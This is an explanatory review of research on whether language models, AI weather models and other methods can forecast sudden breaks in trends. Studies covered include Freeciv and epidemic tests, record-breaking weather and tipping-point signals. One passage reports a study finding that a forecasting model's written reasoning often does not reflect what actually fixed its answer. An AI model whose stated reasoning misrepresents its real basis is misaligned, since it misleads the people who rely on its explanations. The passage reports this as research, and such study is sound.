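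The institute also planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Forecasters answer these by giving percentiles of a quantity, which can show whether they assign enough probability to extreme outcomes. Rankings may change as a result, as they did in Merrill and colleagues' tests.

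## Do stronger language models foresee the break or extend the trend?

Few questions in forecasting contests end in a sudden break, so researchers have built tests that contain many. In the most detailed test, from May 2026, Merrill and colleagues asked 29 language models to forecast series, most of which accelerate and then turn. At long range, the more capable models did worse. In November, a team that included all three researchers tested newer models on different questions, and the more capable models mostly did better. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions changed and a few very large errors can determine an average score.

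Inverse scaling is when more capable models do worse on a task. The term comes from a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, that produced 11 datasets on which larger models did worse. One suggested cause was that models repeat a memorised sequence instead of following the prompt's instructions. Later work found that the largest models did better again on many such tasks.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The models they tested scored from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). Each model gave five percentiles for a future quantity, from the 10th to the 90th, which they scored by CRPS, a measure of accuracy across the whole distribution. They then compared the models' capability and accuracy rankings using a rank correlation, where +1 means the two orders match exactly and −1 means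 one is the reverse of the other.

### A strategy game

The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game that the Forecasting Research Institute also uses for conditional questions. Programs played every civilisation. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a text report of about 350 lines, and asked them to forecast six quantities, such as a civilisation's treasury or its number of cities, at 30-turn intervals up to turn 270. The games were new, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

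More capable models forecast clearly better thirty turns ahead (correlation +0.67), but at 210 turns the correlation was −0.42. The reversal came from quantities that can fall. Treasuries dropped more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and territory, population and city counts declined in 35% to 48%. At the longest horizon, all four had negative correlations, from −0.46 for the treasury to −0.10 for cities, while the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and the overall score had positive ones. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. The other three falling quantities together had a correlation of −0.26, which could easily be chance.

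*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the game benchmark in more detail. The nine models examined most closely made almost no errors when asked about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports. But they underestimated the risk of a crash. At the two longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile forecasts, when only one in ten should have. In a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast was only about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all the answer ranges.

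### Epidemics with a control

To find out what causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 epidemics from the SIR model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, then peak and decline. The language models received 60 unlabeled daily counts from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

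In a control set where the series rose in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore doesn't reverse the ranking; the growth before it also has to compound.

A count that rises 20% a day multiplies by about 4 × 10¹⁶ in 210 days, but the simulated populations had at most a million people. A forecaster could rule out nearly all of that growth without knowing when the authorities would act, but only if they knew that the numbers were infections.

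### Size and post-training

The 29 models differ in many ways besides capability, so for a cleaner comparison Merrill and colleagues took two sizes of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each size comes in a base version, which continues text, and an instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. All four models continued the same 100 synthetic epidemics, ten times each. The table gives the median CRPS in daily cases, where lower is better.

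| Llama 3.1 version | 16 days ahead | 90 days ahead | 210 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 1,300 | 270 | 190 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 1,000 | 310 | 230 |
| 405 billion, base | 1,500 | 550 | 680 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 1,500 | 9,400 | 23,000 |

At 16 days the versions were about equally good. At 210 days the larger base model's median error was more than three times the smaller base model's, and the larger instruct model's was 34 times that of its own base version. The smaller instruct model did almost as well as its base version on a typical epidemic, but in 41% of cases its error was at least ten times the base version's. For the larger instruct model, that share was 63%. On straight-line series without a crash, the share was zero for both instruct models.

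So size and post-training each made the problem worse in this family, and together they made it much worse. Post-training includes several steps, such as instruction tuning and training on human feedback, and Meta has not released the versions between them, so the experiment can't show which step is responsible. The failure isn't just a result of asking for five percentiles, because it also appeared when the Llama models wrote out the next numbers instead.

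### Real series

Merrill and colleagues then used historical data, again as bare numbers. The data were COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas up to December 2005, consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations, and weekly measles counts by state from 1928 to 1962, the last season before a vaccine. The measles set has 1,339 state-seasons. For each one, the model receives 12 weeks of counts, starting from the late-summer low, and forecasts the next 20 weeks.

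| Test | Correlation at the shortest horizon | Correlation at long range or over all horizons | 95% interval for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, six quantities | +0.67 | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Synthetic epidemics | | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 | | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 36 months ahead | | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
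| Hyperinflation | | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles | +0.64 | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| Influenza, modern US seasons | | +0.14 | Not significant |
| Influenza, epidemics of 1919–1951 | | +0.22 | Not significant |

Influenza showed no reversal. Before testing either disease, the researchers had predicted that a reversal would appear only where growth is steep enough for extrapolation to go badly wrong. Even in the fastest-growing of the older influenza epidemics, the median overshoot was only about threefold. This supports their explanation, although the test on the older epidemics included only seven models and could not have detected a modest effect.

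The intervals for Freeciv and measles nearly reach zero, and they reflect only how much the result depends on the choice of models. The 60 COVID-19 series come from one pandemic and the 19 housing series from one crash, so they are much closer to two independent cases than to 79.

### What a high 90th percentile costs

Most of the reversal comes from the upper tail. In Freeciv, the correlation between capability and accuracy on the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. More capable models raised their high estimates to follow the growth and left their low estimates where they were.

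The pinball (percentile) loss shows why this is heavily penalized. For a 90th percentile forecast, the loss is 0.1 for each unit the forecast is too high and 0.9 for each unit it is too low. Suppose one forecaster gives 10,000 cases as the 90th percentile for an epidemic and another gives 1,000. The epidemic either breaks at 200 cases or grows to 9,000.

| 90th percentile | Cost if it breaks at 200 | Cost if it reaches 9,000 | Average cost if growth has a 5% chance | Average cost if growth has a 20% chance |
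|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 980 | 100 | 936 | 804 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 7,200 | 436 | 1,504 |

If c is the chance of continued growth, the two forecasts cost the same when

980(1 − c) + 100c = 80(1 − c) + 7,200c,

which gives c = 900/8,000, or about 11%. The higher figure pays only above that chance. A high upper tail is therefore not an error in itself. A hospital manager who thinks growth has a 20% chance of continuing should prefer it, even though it will look foolish four times out of five.

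The chance of continued growth in a test set therefore determines which estimate scores better. Every synthetic epidemic broke, so this chance was zero and the high estimate always scored worse. Merrill and colleagues also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had broken, so the forecaster's dilemma arises again. They did not test fast growth that continues, arguing that it would add no information, but it would have shown whether the stronger models' high estimates score better when the trend holds, which a planner would need to know.

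### The same forecasts under two scores

More capable models did better on Freeciv's yes/no questions when scored by Brier (a correlation of +0.45). To check that this was not due to the type of question, Merrill and colleagues took the five-percentile forecasts for the four quantities that can fall and used each one to calculate the probability that the quantity would end above its median outcome. More capable models did better when these probabilities were scored by Brier (+0.50), but worse when the original forecasts were scored by CRPS (−0.51).

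A stronger model can have a better average Brier score than a weaker one but a worse average percentile loss, as an invented example shows. Two models forecast ten epidemics, of which nine reach 2,000 cases and one breaks at 200. The stronger model always gives an 80% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and the weaker one always gives 60%. The stronger model has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.18 (lower is better). For the 90th percentile, the stronger model forecasts 3,000 cases in each of the nine epidemics that grow, but in the tenth it extends an early burst of growth to 100,000. The weaker model forecasts 1,500 every time. The stronger model has the lower percentile loss in each of the nine (100 against 450), but its loss in the tenth is 9,980 against 130, so its average is 1,088 and the weaker model's is 418. One forecast can reverse the ranking this way because a loss measured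 in cases, unlike a Brier score, has no upper limit.

The measles data follow this pattern closely. At 16 weeks, stronger models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from a count that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, so the stronger models' worse CRPS must come mainly from thresholds above that range, at case counts few states reached.

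The models generally predicted too few measles cases, extending the growth too little in a typical season. At 16 weeks, the outcome exceeded the average model's median 90% of the time and its 90th percentile 79% of the time, rather than the expected 10%. Stronger models did somewhat better because their ranges were wider, so outcomes exceeded their 90th percentiles closer to 10% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes also exceeded the 90th percentile about four times as often as they should have.

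The poor average scores come from a small number of extremely large forecasts. On measles, three mid-capability Mistral models had a mean CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while three other models, including o4-mini and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, had means above 100,000. Over 1,339 series, a mean of 100,000 requires a total error of about 134 million cases, and a single extreme forecast could account for all of it. Merrill and colleagues describe the failure as overcommitment to growth, which fits these rare forecasts, but the typical forecast for a measles season was too low.

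Whether this makes greater capability harmful depends on how people use the forecasts. A program that orders vaccines automatically could do great damage by acting on one absurd number, but a health official would reject a forecast that exceeded the state's population. Capping forecasts at the population would remove the worst errors, even if the model got no better at predicting when epidemics turn.

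### What naming the domain did

If the models were extrapolating numbers without context, telling them what the numbers measured should have helped. Naming the subject worked much better in some domains than in others. A vague warning that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped only partly with house prices.

For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86, from negative to positive. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the synthetic epidemics but stayed negative for both, and it did not change for hyperinflation. In a separate measles test, adding one sentence identifying the series as data on a communicable disease raised the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

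The COVID-19 improvement is hard to interpret because a model given the country and the date may have memorized the case counts in training, and stronger models would have memorized more. The same applies to American house prices after 2005. The sentence about a communicable disease is a fairer test because it gives neither place nor year. It helped but did not fully remove the problem.

Hyperinflation is the most instructive failure because the models could describe the history. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model in the study, got all 12 right. The other two answers were about Indonesia in 1993–97 and correctly described a boom, since the currency collapsed only during the forecast period.

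When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the 1985–1989 data, it wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)" and that this added uncertainty on the downside. It continued with "But following the trend..." and gave median forecasts about seven million times the eventual outcome. If the forecast was for 48 months ahead, the longest horizon in the test, overstating the monthly growth factor by 39% would be enough to produce such an error. Currency reform is the usual way such episodes end, but the model gave that possibility almost no weight in its numerical forecasts.

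The sentence about currency reform may have played no part in producing the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a small model trained for forecasting and found that its answer was largely fixed before it began to write out its reasoning. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast without changing the written reasoning. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and these gave better calibrated probabilities than the ones the model stated. That suggests some of the missing uncertainty is present inside the model. They did not test forecasts of price series, so the link to the Brazilian case is only plausible.

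### Objections to the May result

Merrill and colleagues set the models' reasoning to its lowest level in every test with a time series, but more reasoning may not help much. In Freeciv, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned at their normal settings, stronger than the −0.42 for the whole panel. They also reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, and the models' errors at 16 weeks changed by less than 5%. GPT-5.1 improved more at 8 and 12 weeks, by roughly 8% to 16%.

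A more important limitation is that none of the models could run code, search the web or look up a population. An AI forecaster with a Python interpreter could fit an epidemic model or check a forecast against an upper limit. The May study therefore measures what a model does with numbers in its prompt, and its results may not carry over to the systems that now compete with superforecasters.

The measles result also depends on which models are in the panel. Without the three Mistral models, two of which are the same model under different names, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could be chance. But the researchers also drew 10,000 random panels with one model from each family of releases, and the correlation was negative in all of them, for both measles and Freeciv. Among OpenAI's ten models alone, the correlation in Freeciv was −0.80. The direction of the result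 is therefore fairly secure for this generation of models, but its size is uncertain.

The measles cases were partly chosen for their breaks, although the researchers present measles as the test in which they were not. The researchers excluded small outbreaks and used the complete season to start each forecast before the peak. A health department in October doesn't know whether its state will have a large outbreak or when it will peak.

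### Newer models

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a rebuilt version of *ForecastBench-Sim* under the same name. The 24 models they tested had capability scores of up to 162 and included Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used three simulators: Freeciv, the city-building game Micropolis, and Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease person by person. They ran 1,000 different continuations from each saved world, so they could compare a forecast with the range of possible outcomes instead of just one.

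Stronger models now did better at forecasting quantities in all three. The table's simple baseline adds the average change seen in other simulated worlds to the current value.

| Simulator | Correlation of capability with accuracy | Models that beat the simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | +0.82 | 11 of 24 |
| Freeciv | +0.59 | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim | +0.75 | 19 of 24 |

The Freeciv correlation was positive at every horizon, up to 150 turns ahead, so the reversal seen in May did not reappear. But none of the new quantity questions is about the treasury, which crashed most often and contributed most to the earlier result. Only about 45 of the 300 are about population, territory or the number of cities, and another 15 are about the overall score. The rest are about running totals that can only grow, such as cities captured or wonders completed. These are like the technology count, which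 stronger models already forecast better in May.

The epidemic test also changed. In Starsim, the models get a report that gives the region's population (5,000), the number of contacts each person has and how long an infection lasts. These figures imply a limit to growth, and stronger models use them better. That fits the view that the May failure came largely from unlabelled exponential growth. But only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast that puts the report's figures into the standard epidemic equations. Anyone who needs an epidemic forecast and knows those figures would currently do better to run the equations, or to have a model run them.

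The November team returned to the measles series and found that forecasts still ran too low. At 20 weeks, the outcome exceeded the forecast 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. All 28 models in that analysis had this problem. Freeciv forecasts had it too, with 56% of outcomes above the 75th percentile at 150 turns. In a matched subset of measles seasons, naming the disease raised the share of outcomes above the 75th percentile from 85.5% to 91.8%. Such a label seems to discourage absurdly high forecasts and push ordinary ones even lower, which would explain why the same kind of prompt improved CRPS in May but worsened calibration here.

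On yes/no questions about rare events, the models made the opposite error. In Micropolis, disasters such as plane crashes and fires happen at random or when a city crosses some limit. Lee and colleagues collected 940 questions whose true probability, measured over the 1,000 continuations, was above zero and no more than 5%. The average true probability was 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Stronger models overestimated less (the correlation between capability and the average forecast was −0.68), but none beat a constant forecast of 5%. Choosing questions for their low true probability exaggerates this error, since an uncertain forecaster's errors on such questions will be mostly upward.

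The number of questions in a prompt also affects the forecasts. The error on rare events was more than twice as large with one question per prompt as with 50 (0.241 against 0.100 on a logarithmic score). When asked one question at a time, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions. That figure appeared in the prompt as an example of the answer format, so a small model asked for the chance of a single unlikely disaster may repeat a number from its instructions.

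So a newer model may overestimate how likely a rare event is and underestimate how large it will become. Both errors distort estimates of expected harm. Neither panel included GPT-6 Astra or later models, and both mostly used low reasoning settings and no tools. To check the May result directly, researchers could give current models the same growing series, with and without labels, and include series whose growth continues.

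### Other forecasting methods at a break

Statistical and neural forecasting methods don't foresee breaks either, but they differ in how quickly they recover. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a controlled test with 300 artificial monthly series. Each has two versions, identical until one suddenly jumps by three times the typical spread of the series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions, and the difference in error shows how much error the jump added.

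A method that repeats last year's values was unaffected unless the jump fell within the most recent year. AutoETS, which smooths the whole history, lost a little accuracy from any jump six or more months old. NHITS, a neural network given only the most recent 18 months, was barely affected by older jumps but did badly when one fell inside that window. The best method therefore depends on how long ago the last break was, and a forecaster may not yet know that there has been one.

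*4Cast Lab* (2026) compares ten models' forecasts of the US unemployment rate with those of a random walk, which predicts no change. The models were tuned on data up to early 2010 and tested on the following 185 months, including April 2020, when the rate jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%. The models that did best on the earlier data did 9% to 35% worse than the random walk in the test. The differences were not statistically significant, partly because a single month can account for most of a decade's forecast error.

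Giving a model information about a break after it has started does help. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tests this on shares that add up to a whole, in four regions, with 28 forecasts made between July 2020 and January 2021. Two models that included a term for the break had average errors of 0.92 and 0.93, against 1.21 for a model without one. That model's forecast ranges contained the actual outcome only 54% of the time. Someone had to recognise the break and add the term by hand, much as virologists had to describe a new variant before PandemicLLM could use the information.

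## Which methods can forecast something outside past experience?

Models fitted to a time series usually adapt to a break only after a person has noticed it. To forecast something that has never happened, a method needs information that the series doesn't contain, such as the physics of the system, similar events elsewhere or signs that the system is becoming unstable. Weather is the best field for testing such methods, because forecasters get outcomes for thousands of places every day, and some of those outcomes break records.

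### Storms missing from the training data

Conventional weather models calculate forecasts from the equations that govern the atmosphere's motion. AI weather models learn from data to predict the atmosphere's next state, typically six hours later, and repeat that prediction to forecast further ahead. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models run far faster than conventional ones and are more accurate on most average scores.

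Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained the model, FourCastNet, on several versions of the data for 1979–2015. One version was complete. Another left out every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm), which removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. A control version left out a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. They trained the model five times on each version and then used it to forecast 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

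The complete and control versions forecast these cyclones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast almost no pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. All its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so a user would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

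Ordinary checks would have missed the problem, because the versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of cyclones. As in the forecasting contests, average accuracy was little indication of accuracy in the rare cases.

The researchers also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better on Category 5 cyclones in that basin than the version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere, and in the western Pacific the model matched the version trained on all the data for three of 13 storms. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, although the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing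 moisture, so wind and pressure behave differently in each. FourCastNet could therefore generalize from one ocean basin to another, but not from weak storms to strong ones or between types of storm.

The same distinction explains a well-known success. In April 2024 about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that the training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. They also showed that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai draws on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This evidence is indirect because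 they did not retrain the model without the similar storms, which would have been very expensive. But GraphCast did poorly on storms near the limit of what the whole hemisphere had produced. Another AI model, FuXi, forecast less than the old local maximum for Dubai five days ahead.

Whether an event lies outside past experience depends on the reference class, just as its base rate does. For example, Dubai's rain was unprecedented for the city but not for storms of its kind.

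### Record heat, cold and wind

Removing storms from the training data is a clean test, but it covers one model and one kind of weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies events in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 records for the same place and month. It counts 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020, though neighbouring places often set records in the same event.

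Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models mostly did better over all days, but HRES beat them on heat, cold and wind records at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. They conclude that AI models interpolate between past weather patterns and struggle to extrapolate beyond them.

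Critics answer that the AI models in this test were never meant to forecast extremes. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the evidence gives a 20% chance of 44°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is 39.2°C, which is below a record of 40°C despite the 20% chance of breaking it. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore be too low on record days, and by more on the most extreme ones.

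That explains why the errors grow with the margin, but it can't explain the whole gap. If HRES forecast one of the two outcomes with the right probabilities, its typical (root-mean-square) error on the 44°C days would be 5.4°C, against 4.8°C for the average forecast. HRES did better on those days, so it must have had another advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast extremes more often or reference data that favored it.

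A fairer test compares ensembles, sets of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They tested the physics ensemble with and without a standard statistical correction for its past errors.

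| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, 3 days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, 12 hours to 5 days ahead | Heat records per record forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0 | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

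The AI ensembles were also well calibrated for records, with a ratio close to 1 in the last column. The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records, but it forecast too many.

These results depend on which data count as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which its forecasts start, contains 795,818. Only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the ECMWF analysis, which their developers had used in training, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. Against weather stations, a more neutral reference, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

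Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on temperatures and winds well beyond the 1979–2021 records, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution past a threshold. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two local standard deviations beyond it. However, only 28 cases were that extreme, and they may come from just a few heatwaves.

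Much of the advantage came from cases in which no record fell. The physics ensemble forecast the most extreme heat about eight times too often. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's error over the whole distribution was 18% larger than the physics ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that a system will forecast an extreme well when one occurs. For wind, two of the three better AI ensembles lost their advantage at the most extreme thresholds in forecasts made ten days ahead.

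Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which explains part of the disagreement. It finds that HRES tends to score better when only observed extremes count, and AI models generally score better when the score also penalises false alarms. The AI models tend to miss records, while HRES tends to forecast records that don't occur. One of the scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, while scoring only observed extremes ignores false alarms. A city that can respond by cheaply opening cooling centres should accept more false alarms than one that would have to evacuate people.

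AI ensembles still have trouble with storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, the best one gave better probabilities for the storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, but the peak winds it forecast were too weak.

None of these ensemble studies repeated the experiment of removing extremes from the training data. A new local heat record may resemble heat from other places in that data, so the results are better evidence that models can apply patterns from one place to another than that they can forecast something unprecedented. In either case, weather ensembles can estimate the probability and timing of an extreme only days ahead.

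### Fitting outcomes and simulating a mechanism

A physics-based model can forecast temperatures that have never occurred before, because the equations of motion still apply to them. An AI model learns the same relationships only for the conditions its data cover. However, physics-based models approximate clouds and other small-scale processes, and these approximations can also fail in extreme conditions.

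Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 journal papers and found some of the largest and most consistent gains in systems that combine AI and physics models. During the floods in North China in July 2023, a regional physics model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when an AI model supplied the weather at its borders, compared with three days when a conventional global model supplied it.

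The review also describes a case in which learning from typical weather may have helped with timing. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and the temperature dropped by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models forecast its arrival better than physics models, which moved it too slowly. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually move. Learning from typical fronts may also explain why the AI models failed to reproduce this one's extremely sharp edge.

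Few fields have equations as good as those used in weather forecasting. Epidemiology has some, but COVID-19 waves often turned because people changed their behaviour, which most models left out. Conflict models have no such equations and are mostly trained on data about past violence.

Simulation can also help people identify possibilities. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts with a real hurricane and searches for small changes to its initial conditions that would have made it much worse. Hakim and Agrawal turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that follows a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes. The method gives an emergency planner a detailed scenario, but not its probability or date.

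### Early-warning signals before a tipping point

Some systems change suddenly after a long period of gradual pressure, as when a clear lake turns murky after years of fertiliser runoff. Near such a tipping point, the forces that restore the system weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A forecaster may be able to detect this slower recovery without ever having seen the system tip.

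Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, a the share of a disturbance that remains one step later, and s the size of new random shocks e, which have a variance of 1. Then

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + s·eₜ.

If a is steady, the variance of x is s²/(1 − a²), and the correlation between one value and the next (the autocorrelation) is a. As the tipping point approaches, a rises towards 1, so both increase. If a goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes 6.6 steps to shrink by half instead of one, and the variance becomes about four times as large.

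False alarms are common because other changes can look like an approaching tipping point. Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance even if the system is just as stable. With 50 observations in each of two periods, a stable system with a = 0.5 will also show a rise of at least 0.2 in its estimated autocorrelation about one time in eight by chance. If one in 100 monitored lakes is close to tipping, treating such a rise as a warning gives about 12 false alarms and at most one true one.

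Researchers who test early warning signals only on systems that collapsed overestimate how well the signals work. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that had shifted purely by chance and found that they showed the usual warning signs unusually often.

Neural networks can detect warning signs other than variance and autocorrelation. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a network on simulated series from many randomly generated equations. Very different systems behave alike near a tipping point, so the network could recognise one in systems outside its training data. On 268 series from models and real data, including climate records, it did much better than variance and autocorrelation. It also indicated the type of shift to expect, such as whether the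 system would start to oscillate. In 2023 Bury and other colleagues extended the method to systems that change in discrete steps and tested it on clusters of beating chick-heart cells.

Predicting when the shift will happen is much harder. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, examined attempts to predict a tipping date for the Atlantic's overturning circulation by extrapolating its loss of stability. They concluded that gaps in the observations and the assumptions behind the extrapolation make such dates unreliable.

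Early-warning signals are most useful for detecting that a hazard has risen. They can't give a probability without a base rate for that kind of system, and they don't work for breaks caused by a single large shock, such as the American raid that removed Maduro, which didn't depend on the slow weakening of a stable state.

### Training a model on disruptions in the news

A language model can learn to forecast from the outcomes of its own past forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim of Lightning Rod Labs trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, to forecast jumps in an index of supply-chain disruption (*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, 2026). The index uses trade data and has a monthly value for each of 25 countries and 88 types of product.

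For each country or product, the model received the index for the current and previous months and recent news articles. It gave the probability that the index would rise the next month by more than one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. The researchers trained it on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, using the log score as the reward, and tested it on 452 questions from the following four months. The index rose by that much in 10.4% of the test questions.

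| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct among the 10% of questions it rated riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 34.8% |
| Always the past frequency (14.9%) | 0.095 | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 8.7% |
| Same model before training | 0.143 | 0.174 | 13.0% |

The riskiest 10% is about 46 questions, so the trained model was right on 16 of them and GPT-5 on four, which is about as many as random choice would give. There were about 47 jumps in total, so a firm that checked only the trained model's 46 strongest warnings would have caught about a third of the jumps and investigated 30 false alarms.

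Training clearly improved the probabilities, but it is less clear that the news caused the improvement. Turtel and colleagues did not compare the model with a simple statistical rule based on the index alone, or with a version that received no articles. In their published example, the trained model starts with a calculation from the index's volatility and adjusts it only slightly for the news. A regression on recent values might have captured much of the gain, as it did for conflict.

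The study also tests recurring jumps within one period. A rise that happens about one month in ten is a disruption but hardly a break with the past. The study excludes data from before 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of COVID-19, the largest structural break in supply chains in the index's recent history. All 452 test questions fall in four months, so one event, such as a new tariff, could affect dozens of them. The method helps estimate the probability of familiar disruptions a month ahead, and helps somewhat in predicting when they will happen. Its performance in a crisis unlike those of 2022–2025 is unknown.

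### Replaying a world with one change

A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead a planner. Planners usually need a causal forecast, which estimates how much one event would change the chance of another. Alexander illustrates the difference with elections and the economy.

Suppose the economy is weak half the time. The opposition wins 80% of elections when the economy is weak and 20% when it is strong. A recession follows in 60% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins. When the opposition wins, the chance of a recession is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. When the government wins, it is 20%. Both conditional forecasts are right, but electing the opposition has no effect on the economy.

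A forecaster can remove the error here by comparing weak economies only with weak ones and strong only with strong. But there are usually many such factors, and ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast. An AI system could forecast each one at a modest cost. Alexander reports that at least one company already does something like this, though nobody has published a test of how well it works. Prediction markets can't settle the question because they can pay traders only on observable events, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other government.

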